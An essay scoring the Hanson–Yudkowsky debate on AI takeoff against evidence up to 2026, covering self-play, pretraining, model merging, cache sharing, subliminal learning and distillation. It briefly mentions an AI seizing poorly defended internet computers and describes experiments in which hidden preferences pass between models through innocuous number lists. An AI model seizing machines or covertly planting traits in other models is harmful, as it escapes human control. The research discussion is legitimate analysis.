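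For a language model, the test's result depends on when the labels are changed. The model receives English text as numbers that stand for tokens. Shuffling those numbers before training would make no difference, because the model learns from patterns of use which tokens behave like the names of cities. Shuffling them after training would make the model produce nonsense, much as Hanson said a person would. Hanson was therefore right that the test reveals little about a finished mind, and Yudkowsky was right that labels have no meaning without a dense network of learned connections behind them. Cyc's links were far too sparse to provide that network.

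By 2011 Yudkowsky called Cyc "an iota of evidence" against Hanson's view, because Lenat had given the program a great deal of knowledge and it had not taken off (p. 474). Hanson said at the debate that Cyc was impressive but apparently did not have enough knowledge yet. In July he added that Lenat might also have "sought the wrong content or format" (p. 497). His guess about the format was good, but it came two and a half years after he had praised the project.

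The verdict on hand-coded knowledge favours Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the debate in 2023, reached the same verdict, noting that the most advanced AI systems do not need Cyc's facts, though the company still has customers and Cyc's conclusions are easier to audit than a neural network's. If this outcome had a probability of 0.95 on Yudkowsky's view and 0.5 on Hanson's, because Hanson had hedged, it multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 1.9. Someone who started at even odds would then give Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 66 per cent.

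However, Lenat's theory was both that an AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge and that people would have to enter it by hand until the machine could read. Cyc's failure counts mainly against the second claim. The database eventually held about 25 million facts and rules, according to the 2023 scoring. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, which is 8,000 times as much even if each fact or rule is worth ten tokens of text. Cyc may have failed partly because typing is far too slow to collect as much content as Lenat and Hanson thought necessary.

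### Go without human games

Yudkowsky's best evidence came from Go, a board game that people have studied for thousands of years. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it improved.

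A neural network looks at a position and produces two outputs. One is a set of probabilities, p, for the possible moves, and the other is an estimate, v, of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to decide which lines to explore. This search usually finds better moves than the network alone, and produces an improved set of probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

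error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

(The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters.) Reducing the first term brings the network's estimate closer to the actual result, and reducing the second brings its move probabilities closer to those found by the search. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round. The network learns only from the rules and the program's own calculations, without any human games.

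AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing 20 games a day would need about 670 years to play as many. The program then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none, using four specialised chips against that version's 48. During training it found several of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured previously unknown variations. It learned the "ladder", a long chase across the board, only much later in training, although this is one of the first things human beginners learn.

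The most useful result for the dispute over content came from a second network of the same design, which Silver and colleagues trained to predict expert moves from human games. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that the same approach reached superhuman play in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, again with no knowledge of either game beyond its rules.

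Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. As he understood Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains in AI, yet the program had discarded centuries of it and improved. He recalled having said that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought AlphaGo Zero had confirmed this. He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world, whereas real life is full of facts that someone has to collect. He answered that people who relied on this difference for safety should write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it, because the world would end if it was false. He also admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

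Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Programs have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression finds patterns in data that no person could see. Most practical problems still need complicated combinations of such tools. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more tool, and its discovery did not show that the world was close to having all the tools it needed. He thought better evidence would be whether the strongest systems with a broad range of abilities turned out to be complex.

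Hanson was right that one board game reveals little about the whole economy. But he mostly defended the need for many tools and said little about why centuries of human Go knowledge had proved so little use. Someone who thought minds were powerful mainly because of their content should have been at least a little surprised by that. The limits of AlphaGo Zero's result come mainly from the nature of Go. A program can easily play millions of games, and every completed game has a winner, even when both sides move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. Most tasks don't allow this.

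### StarCraft and Dota 2

Video games are closer to real life, because players act continuously and cannot see most of what their opponents are doing. The 2023 scoring counted StarCraft II and Dota 2 slightly in Hanson's favour, on the grounds that neither DeepMind's StarCraft program nor OpenAI's Dota program could train without starting from human data. That is true of the StarCraft program, but the Dota program did not need human data to start.

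DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft by imitating recorded human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked human players. Further training against many versions of itself raised it above 99.8 per cent. This later training still drew on human games, rewarding the program for following strategies taken from them and penalising it whenever its choices drifted from those of the version trained only by imitation.

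Vinyals and colleagues needed human data because some StarCraft strategies are hard to discover by trial and error. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops will usually do worse if it starts building aircraft, since aircraft are useful only after a long series of correct decisions. Random experiments almost never produce the whole series, so the program learns to avoid aircraft. In a simplified version of the experiment, the team measured how much each use of human data helped. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four.

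| StarCraft player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Trained with no human data | 149 |
| The game's easiest built-in opponent | 418 |
| The game's "elite" built-in opponent | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then training by self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program was worse than the easiest opponent that comes with StarCraft, nearly the opposite of the result in Go. However, these test runs were much shorter than AlphaStar's main training, so they do not rule out that a program could master StarCraft without human games.

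OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five, its program for playing the five-a-side video game Dota 2, learned by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day and used "no human data". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) supports this as far as recorded games are concerned. The program played against its latest version in 80 per cent of training games and against older versions in the rest. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions by two games to none, and it then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

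People put knowledge into OpenAI Five in other ways. Programmers wrote the rules for which items to buy and in what order to develop a character's abilities. They also rewarded the program during the game for things such as collecting resources, choosing these rewards from their own experience of playing. Berner and colleagues call these rewards important for successful training. They also thank one player for his guides and item lists. The program used only 17 of the game's 117 characters. Berner and colleagues believed it could eventually have played better without the scripted purchases, but they did not test this.

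The engineers' experience was also valuable. After ten months of revisions, they trained a second program from scratch with the final settings. It used about a fifth as much compute as the first and won more than 98 per cent of their games. Some of the saving came from avoiding the disruption of repeated changes, but the team could choose the final settings only because of what it had learned during those ten months.

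OpenAI Five weakens the evidence for Hanson in the 2023 scoring, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky the way AlphaGo Zero does. The three games suggest the more limited conclusion that a program can do without human examples when it can find useful behaviour by trial and error, or when people design rewards that lead it there in small steps.

### Reading as a way to acquire content

Language models acquire their content in the first stage of training, called pretraining, when they learn to predict text. This text records a large share of what people know, including facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol, and habits that nobody sets out to teach, such as how a programmer tracks down an error or how a lawyer replies to a difficult letter. This is content in Hanson's sense because it came from a huge number of people over a long time and most of it is specific.

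Developers put a lot of work into choosing the training text. The 2023 scoring described their knowledge of the right mixture as "mildly druidical", since they have to decide, for example, whether computer code should make up 5 or 15 per cent of the text. It noted that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 authors for the section on data, more than for the one on architecture. The later experiments on small models described above found that better text had improved training efficiency more than better model designs had.

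A general learning procedure extracts a language model's knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, whereas Lenat's team entered knowledge fact by fact. In 2011 Hanson described the view he opposed as holding that a machine with the right architecture needs little more than "some access to the Internet or something" to build itself up (p. 445 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook). Pretraining looks rather like that, except that it requires enormous computers.

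Language models also learn from human text quickly, as Yudkowsky expected. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, so reading the model's training text would take nearly 600 such lifetimes, whereas training takes months. The same figures support Hanson on how much content language models needed.

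Yudkowsky got the order wrong, however. In his scenario, a small team uses key insights to build a working AI, which then reads the internet. A language model can do nothing until it is trained on human writing, so a project can't build a working AI first and collect the knowledge afterwards.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting years later under Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post, observed that much of its argument also fitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a simple standard design with a lot of compute had beaten more specialised programs without extra training for each task. The comparison holds for simplicity but not for the role of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero improved after its developers removed human games, whereas GPT-3 was trained almost entirely on human writing.

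The 2023 scoring gave no verdict on human content because its author was unsure whether language models or programs like AlphaGo Zero would matter more for general intelligence. By late 2026 there is much less reason for doubt, since the most general systems all begin with pretraining and nobody has built a comparable one without it. This favours Hanson on whether AI needs human content to start, though Yudkowsky's remarks about downloading knowledge make the outcome less surprising on his view. If the outcome had a probability of 0.8 on Hanson's view and 0.5 on Yudkowsky's, it moves the odds towards Hanson by a factor of 1.6, which takes someone from even odds to about 62 per cent. That slightly overstates the new evidence, because Hanson has already received credit for how much compute training takes, and the need for so much text is one reason it takes so much.

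### Training without human solutions

Developers can remove human examples from the later stages of training. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by trial and error, without seeing human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics and programming and rewarded it when its final answer was correct and in the right format. Its first-attempt success rate on a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

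R1-Zero's training resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but R1-Zero began as a pretrained model that had already processed 14.8 trillion tokens. The problems it trained on also came with known answers. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek started training its main model, R1, on a few thousand readable examples.

The pretrained model was necessary because a model with random parameters would almost never receive a reward to learn from. If it chooses among 50,000 tokens and a correct answer requires ten particular tokens in a row, its chance of producing them is one in 50,000^10, or about one in 10^47. A random Go player, by contrast, wins half its games against another random player, so it has rewards to learn from at the start. Pretraining raises the chance of a correct answer from practically zero to a few per cent, and trial and error can then raise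 it much further.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the human-written problems as well in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Their model invented small programming puzzles and then tried to solve them. In one kind of puzzle it had to predict what a program would output, and in another it had to write a program that fitted some examples. A computer ran the code to check the answers. If the model solved a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for inventing it was:

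reward = 1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0

A puzzle earned no reward if the model always or never solved it, which encouraged puzzles that were hard but possible. Average scores on programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. All three were pretrained models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The larger models gained more from the same method, which suggests that self-generated practice works better when a model starts with more ability.

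Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds new ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. If a model solves a problem in a fraction q of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time will therefore solve the problem at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of 87 per cent. Training that raises the success rate from 2 to 60 per cent makes the model far more useful, although it could already find the solution. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original pretrained models solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. On that evidence, reinforcement learning mostly helped models find good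 answers that pretraining had already made possible. Researchers at Nvidia reported a different result in *ProRL* (2025). After much longer training on more varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that its starting version could not solve however many times it tried.

Human knowledge also shapes what AI systems practise. The companies Patel described, which build exercises for using browsers and spreadsheets, employ people who know how those tasks should be done. A computer can check a proof or a program, but judging a business plan or a medical treatment is slower and often needs an expert or a trial.

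### Mathematics that nobody had written down

If human writing set a ceiling on what language models could do, they could only repeat or recombine what people already knew. Mathematics is a good test of this, because a proof is either valid or not, and a solution to a famous open problem cannot have been in the training text.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points placed on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July another model, Anthropic's Fable, had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be run in reverse.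 Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

These results show that AI models can go beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, since experts had worked on both problems for decades without finding the answers. But the models had learned the definitions, the methods and even the questions from people, so the results do not show that they could have succeeded without human mathematics. Tao's remark also suggests that something better than blind search led to the counterexample. Gifted students also start by learning what others know, and Hanson never claimed that they could not go further.

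Yudkowsky made the more ambitious claim that the right architecture would produce new content so quickly that civilisation's slow accumulation of it would stop mattering. Mathematics offers some support for this, but it shares Go's main advantage, which is that a computer can test ideas without waiting for the outside world. A chemist has to run the reaction, and a doctor has to wait to see whether the patients recover. No system has yet built up experimental knowledge comparable to humanity's at a speed that would leave people far behind.

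It is still unclear how long AI will depend on human knowledge. The evidence from mathematics somewhat favors Yudkowsky, and it weakens the view, which one might draw from Hanson's emphasis on content, that machines would long depend on human discoveries. In most other fields, the answer depends on how much an AI can learn from each experiment and how quickly it can get experiments done.

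## Shared designs and the exchange of learned content between systems

Hanson's distributed takeoff depends on AI systems being able to use each other's improvements and knowledge. If they can't, a local takeoff is much more plausible. If one laboratory finds a way to make its AI learn twice as fast and the others can copy it within months, the whole field speeds up and the inventor gains little ground. If the method works only inside the inventor's own system, the inventor keeps the gain and builds on it. The same applies to knowledge, since a project that can take over what other AIs have learned doesn't have to gather it again.

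### An apple and a steam car

Hanson (2008), in *Test Near, Apply Far*, argued that people should try out new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. In a post of the same day, "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (pages 273 to 286 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook), Yudkowsky similarly examined sharing in the AI research of 2008 and saw that programs exchanged almost nothing they had learned. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but the new program still had to learn everything from them itself.

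Yudkowsky thought the main obstacle was the variety of AI designs. He had seen so many incompatible proposals at AI conferences that he found it hard to imagine any two of the systems trading knowledge. He thought that even creating a language for them to exchange plain facts would take an immense amount of work.

Yudkowsky thought that a common design would help only a little. Suppose two AIs running the same program see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language" (p. 278). He suspected that sharing would get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, up to some very high level of sophistication. He also thought cheap computing power would make it easier for developers to share data and let each AI do its own learning. He allowed an exception for AIs of the same make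 that were deliberately built to trade knowledge.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements in an AI's code. An AI can change its own program far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. A major insight, such as a new general algorithm, might be worth selling, but only a few algorithms had ever come into general use. He also did not think free trade among AIs would make people safe, because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that no one can invest in (p. 282).

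Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins" (pp. 339–343). He wrote that almost every technology starts out in a wide variety of styles, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for letters, and then settles on one that later seems obvious. As people find out what works, and as popular designs gain from their own popularity, competitors adopt a standard and vary only the details. He thought visionaries at a conference would naturally disagree about designs that nobody had yet made to work. Once AI became a commercial product, he expected developers to match standards, and loners who started from scratch to lose to groups that could build on each other's improvements.

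The same post contains one of Hanson's worst guesses. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired architecture (p. 341). Pretraining a language model is close to that. He was nearer the truth in the comments, where he said an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows.

### Designs and methods

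AI designs had converged by 2023. Most leading systems were neural networks, and a large share of those were transformers, so 1a3orn gave Hanson this point in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Developers use transformers for speech and images as well as text. Chip makers and programmers have adapted their products to the transformer. A rival design now has to beat both the transformer and the tools built around it, which is the kind of lock-in Hanson described.

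*KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares small open-weight models from Meta (Llama 3.2), Google (Gemma 3) and Alibaba (Qwen 3). All three are transformers, but they differ in how many layers they have, how many numbers represent each token, how their attention is arranged and how they divide text into tokens. An engineer who knows one of these models can easily work on the others, but can't move a layer from one to another. Outsiders know less about the strongest closed models, because their developers publish few details.

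Hanson was right on this question. Yudkowsky treated the variety of designs in 2008 as the best guide to the future and left it to others to argue for change, which Hanson did. But Yudkowsky did not predict that designs would stay varied forever, and he wrote that his argument held unless conditions changed drastically.

Methods have also transferred well between developers. Google's transformer became the basis of OpenAI's models, DeepMind's Chinchilla result changed how other companies divided computing power between model size and training data, and DeepSeek published a working method for training models to reason soon after OpenAI had shown that it was possible. In a more ordinary example, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) applied a training method that Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had published in 2024 to models from EleutherAI, AMD and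 Alibaba. 1a3orn pointed out that a real improvement to the transformer would help with language, speech and images at once.

Mertens and colleagues attributed a 7.5-fold gain to shared improvements, which gives some idea of how much developers benefit from them. They also found large differences in efficiency between developers, so some useful knowledge stays private. Companies keep this knowledge secret, though their competitors' systems are similar enough to use it.

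The verdict on methods also favours Hanson, though this largely follows from the convergence of designs. Yudkowsky, however, was thinking mainly of changes that an AI makes to its own mind. Rival developers can use a better training procedure that an AI invents, but direct changes to the AI's own parameters may be useless to a model with different parameters.

### Averaging and joining models

The simplest way to combine what two language models have learned is to average their parameters:

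merged parameters = λ × (parameters of model A) + (1 − λ) × (parameters of model B)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. The method works only if each parameter does roughly the same job in both models. For example, training might give two tiny networks a curve detector and a straight-edge detector each, but in opposite orders. The two networks work equally well. But if the curve detector has a weight of 4 on some input and the edge detector has −4, averaging gives 0 in both places, and the merged network detects neither curves nor edges.

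This problem mostly disappears when both models are copies of one base model that developers have trained further, a process called fine-tuning. The copies start with their detectors in the same places and usually don't move them far. Developers can then treat what each copy learned as a list of changes to the base and add the lists together:

merged parameters = base + λ₁ × (copy 1 − base) + λ₂ × (copy 2 − base)

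Copies trained separately on legal documents and on French can be combined into one model in this way, although the changes sometimes interfere with each other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version called ColD Fusion, in which several participants train copies on their own data, average the results and repeat. The base model keeps improving without anyone sharing their data. This is very close to Hanson's idea of a community accumulating content, provided that everyone starts from the same base model.

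Averaging also helps within a single training run. Developers save snapshots of a model as it trains, and the average of several snapshots is often better than the last one. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reviewed such methods and concluded that simple averaging was the best standard practice.

Models that started from different random parameters are much harder to merge. The merging survey reports that mixtures of such models pass through regions of high error, as the two tiny networks do. Some methods try to match the models' internal units before averaging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions several of them but tests only models with a common base. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that most work on merging assumes a shared base or at least compatible structures. A company therefore can't improve its model by averaging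 in a rival's, even if it obtains the rival's parameters.

Another approach leaves both models unchanged and trains a small connecting network between them. Developers have often joined language models to image models this way. In *It does not require superintelligence to share representations between different neural networks*, a discussion that took its title from 1a3orn's post, one participant imagined a model that knew only English and another that knew only Japanese. The participant weakly expected that people could join them into a translator with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train them.

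A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested that people rarely join two language models because most are trained on nearly the same text, so each would gain little from the other. Joining a language model to an image model is worthwhile because the image model has learned things the language model hasn't. If this is right, the scarcity of joined language models is only weak evidence that joining them is difficult.

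### Passing internal states

Models can also exchange the results of their calculations. When a transformer reads a passage, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. Attention uses the keys to find relevant tokens and the values to retrieve information about them. The whole store is called the KV cache. A second model that could use this cache would not have to read the passage itself.

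Several experiments suggest that internal states can carry more information than text does. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* reported improvements of up to 27 per cent over communication in ordinary language, using less than a quarter of the compute and no extra training. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) used a small trained network to convert one model's cache and blend it into another's. Average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 per cent higher than for single models and about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent higher than when the models exchanged text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) mixed the two caches in proportion without a trained network, but this required caches of the same dimensions. Its experiments used only Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which also divide text into tokens in the same way.

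Lee and colleagues tried the harder case of models from different companies. They trained a set of translators to turn one model's cache into another's, with a selector that chose which translators to use for each token. The receiving models averaged 57.6 per cent accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about a passage or general knowledge, which was 95 per cent of their accuracy when they read the text themselves. The best earlier method reached 39.1 per cent.

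A translated cache can resemble the receiving model's own cache and still work badly. When an earlier method converted Llama's cache for Qwen, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to Qwen's own cache (1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction), but Qwen's accuracy fell from 71.6 to 42.1 per cent. This is much like Yudkowsky's example of two AIs with different concepts of an apple. Lee and colleagues showed that people with access to the internals of both models can build the special language he thought such AIs would need, at least for models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

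However, a cache can only save the second model the work of reading a particular document. Once the conversation is over, that model knows no more chemistry or law than before. Trading caches would make a group of AI agents cheaper to run, but it would not let one company's model acquire another's skills.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger way for content to pass between models, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, although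 its training data never mentioned an animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student had the same base model, but not when the models had started from different random parameters. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simple explanation of why a common start should help. Suppose the student starts at the base parameters, and the teacher lies a distance ε away in some direction d. If training on the teacher's numbers moves the student by a small step s, its squared distance from the teacher changes by:

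change = |s|² − 2ε(s · d)

The product s · d is positive if the step goes at least partly in the teacher's direction. A small enough step then makes the change negative, so the student's parameters end up closer to the teacher's. The part of the step in the teacher's direction also helps strengthen the student's preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues proved that s · d tends to be positive when a student with the same starting parameters as the teacher learns to imitate it, though the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. For a student with different starting parameters, the changes that produce a love of cats may be in a very different direction.

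Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was of moderate size and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the instructions given with the questions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same standard introduction as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when given none. The untrained model had mentioned them in 8.9 per cent.

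Tang and colleagues disagreed that LoRA was necessary, because they got the effect when fine-tuning the whole of a 160-million-parameter model. They also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. In the table below, the controls are students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and the gain is the rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal.

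| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

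Models therefore don't strictly need the same starting parameters, but without them the effect is usually tiny. Models with the same design but different starting parameters are almost exactly Yudkowsky's two AIs running the same program, and most of the hidden signal is lost between them. Some of what does get through may not be very hidden. Tang and colleagues made up new lists that matched the biased teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect between copies of the same small model, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another family of models.

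These experiments concern trivial preferences, mostly in small models, and some of the students got worse at ordinary language during the long training. They are still a useful test of whether separately trained models represent things in the same way. Together with the results on averaging, they favour Yudkowsky on the direct exchange of learned content. Copies of a common base can exchange it easily, but that is close to the exception he allowed in 2008. Translated caches count somewhat against him, though so far they have passed on the contents of a text rather than lasting skills.

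### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can avoid all these problems through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This works even when the two models have nothing in common except a language. Language models made by rival companies can read each other's English, whereas Yudkowsky had thought that even a way for different AIs to exchange facts would take an immense amount of work.

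In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train several models from Alibaba and Meta. One Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on its first attempt at the mathematics contest DeepSeek had used to test R1-Zero. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by long trial and error of its own, which took more computing power and brought it to only 47 per cent.

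Much smaller amounts of text can help too. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another Alibaba model of that size on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model's score on the same contest rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent, or from 8 problems to 15 out of 30. With so few problems, the exact size of the gain is uncertain. A thousand answers can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned in pretraining.

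A student learns faster if it can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. The word "Paris" in an answer reveals one choice, whereas the probabilities reveal what the teacher thought of every other token it might have produced. In the method that Tang and colleagues borrowed, the student writes a text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each point. Training then reduces this measure of disagreement:

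disagreement = Σ p_student × log(p_student ÷ p_teacher)

The sum runs over all possible tokens and is zero when the two models agree completely. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a common starting point gave no consistent advantage in the comparisons among small models. Much of the signal was in the probabilities of animal names, even though the texts contained no animal names. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and left out the animal names, almost none of the preference passed from a small model to a larger one. Content that both models express in the same words transfers easily between them, but the remaining, hidden content mostly needs a common starting point to transfer.

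Rivals usually can't use this method on a closed model, because its developer sells the words it produces but withholds most of the probabilities. Other companies can still learn something useful from the words alone, which is probably why major developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on them.

Weaker models can also pass knowledge to stronger ones. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* found that standard distillation often failed when the student model already had knowledge that the teacher lacked. A modified method that divided up the training data transferred some knowledge between nearly all the pretrained models tested, including when the teacher was the weaker model. This is closer to trade than copying is, because both models can gain.

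Learning through outputs counts in Hanson's favour. Yudkowsky foresaw that developers might share data and let each AI do its own learning, and distillation works that way. But the data now include worked answers from other AIs, which are much closer to the ready-made content he said nobody could buy. He thought the need to relearn would keep gains local, but relearning from other AIs' answers helps gains spread.

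### Why the scorers disagreed

1a3orn scored both the exchange of content and the transfer of methods in Hanson's favor, and wrote that the thoughts of different networks were not remotely in different languages. 1a3orn's main examples were joined language and image models, merged image generators, and older networks whose internal representations people reuse for new tasks. One reader was very surprised and thought it was "approximately impossible" to exchange knowledge between two language models except by training on outputs. Another replied that people could do it by averaging models that share a starting point, but the first reader thought this requirement ruled out most large language models.

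A third reader also gave the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. The reader thought this would be very surprising if Hanson were right. Companies do spend enormous sums training new base models, even though their previous models already contain most of the same facts. They would have every reason to move those facts into a new design if they could do it cheaply. The argument is strong for parameters but weaker for knowledge in general, since it may be easier to train a new model on the same text, and the new model can also learn from the old one's answers.

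1a3orn was therefore right about methods, copies of a common base, and deliberately built connections. The critics were right about separately trained language models, whose parameters nobody can easily pool. Rough probabilities for the four outcomes show how much these points offset each other.

| Outcome | Probability on Hanson's view | Probability on Yudkowsky's view | Effect on the odds for Hanson |
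|---|---|---|---|
| Designs converge | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 2.0 |
| Methods then work for other developers | 0.95 | 0.8 | × 1.2 |
| Separately trained models can't cheaply pool parameters | 0.4 | 0.7 | × 0.6 |
| Models learn well from each other's answers | 0.8 | 0.5 | × 1.6 |

Together these rows multiply the odds in Hanson's favour by about 2.2, which would take a reader from even odds to just under 70 per cent. The result depends heavily on the last row. That row doesn't count for a reader who thinks Yudkowsky's remark about sharing data made distillation as likely on his view as on Hanson's, and that reader would end up at about 58 per cent.

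## One dominant project or many close competitors

Easy copying makes it hard for one AI project to stay far ahead, but other forces can widen the gap between competitors. For example, a rich company can outspend its rivals and use the profits to outspend them again. Hanson tried to list all such forces early in the debate, in a post called "Friendliness Factors" (16 November 2008; pages 12 to 17 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook). He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked what determines how much better the best product will be than the second best, the average and the worst.

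Hanson named fifteen factors that affect the gaps between competing firms. Gaps grow if the firms start with unequal resources, if winning one round helps a firm win the next, or if the first to arrive can easily take something valuable. They shrink if firms need inputs from each other, learn each other's secrets, follow common standards or own shares in each other. A firm with a worse product can still survive if it finds a niche or if customers don't care much about quality.

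Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it. He expected competitors to share less if they thought they were racing for the "Holy Grail". He also noted that many people can use the same design, whereas an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. Neither man weighted the factors, so the list can't predict the size of a lead, but anyone can check which factors are present in the AI industry of 2026.

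### What pulls developers apart

Developers' resources are very unequal. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter of 2026, which few organisations could match. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's yearly AI Index, cited in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

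Using more training compute does not reliably produce a better model. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Data it published in May 2026 include three models with similar scores but very different amounts of training compute.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
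| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148.2 |

By these estimates xAI used 86 times as much compute as Moonshot, a Chinese company, for about the same result. Moonshot finished six months later, so it had more published research and more of its rivals' models to learn from. Epoch AI calls the first two compute figures speculative, but the errors would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 86. Unequal resources favour the richest developers, but a follower can reach a given level with a small fraction of the compute a pioneer used.

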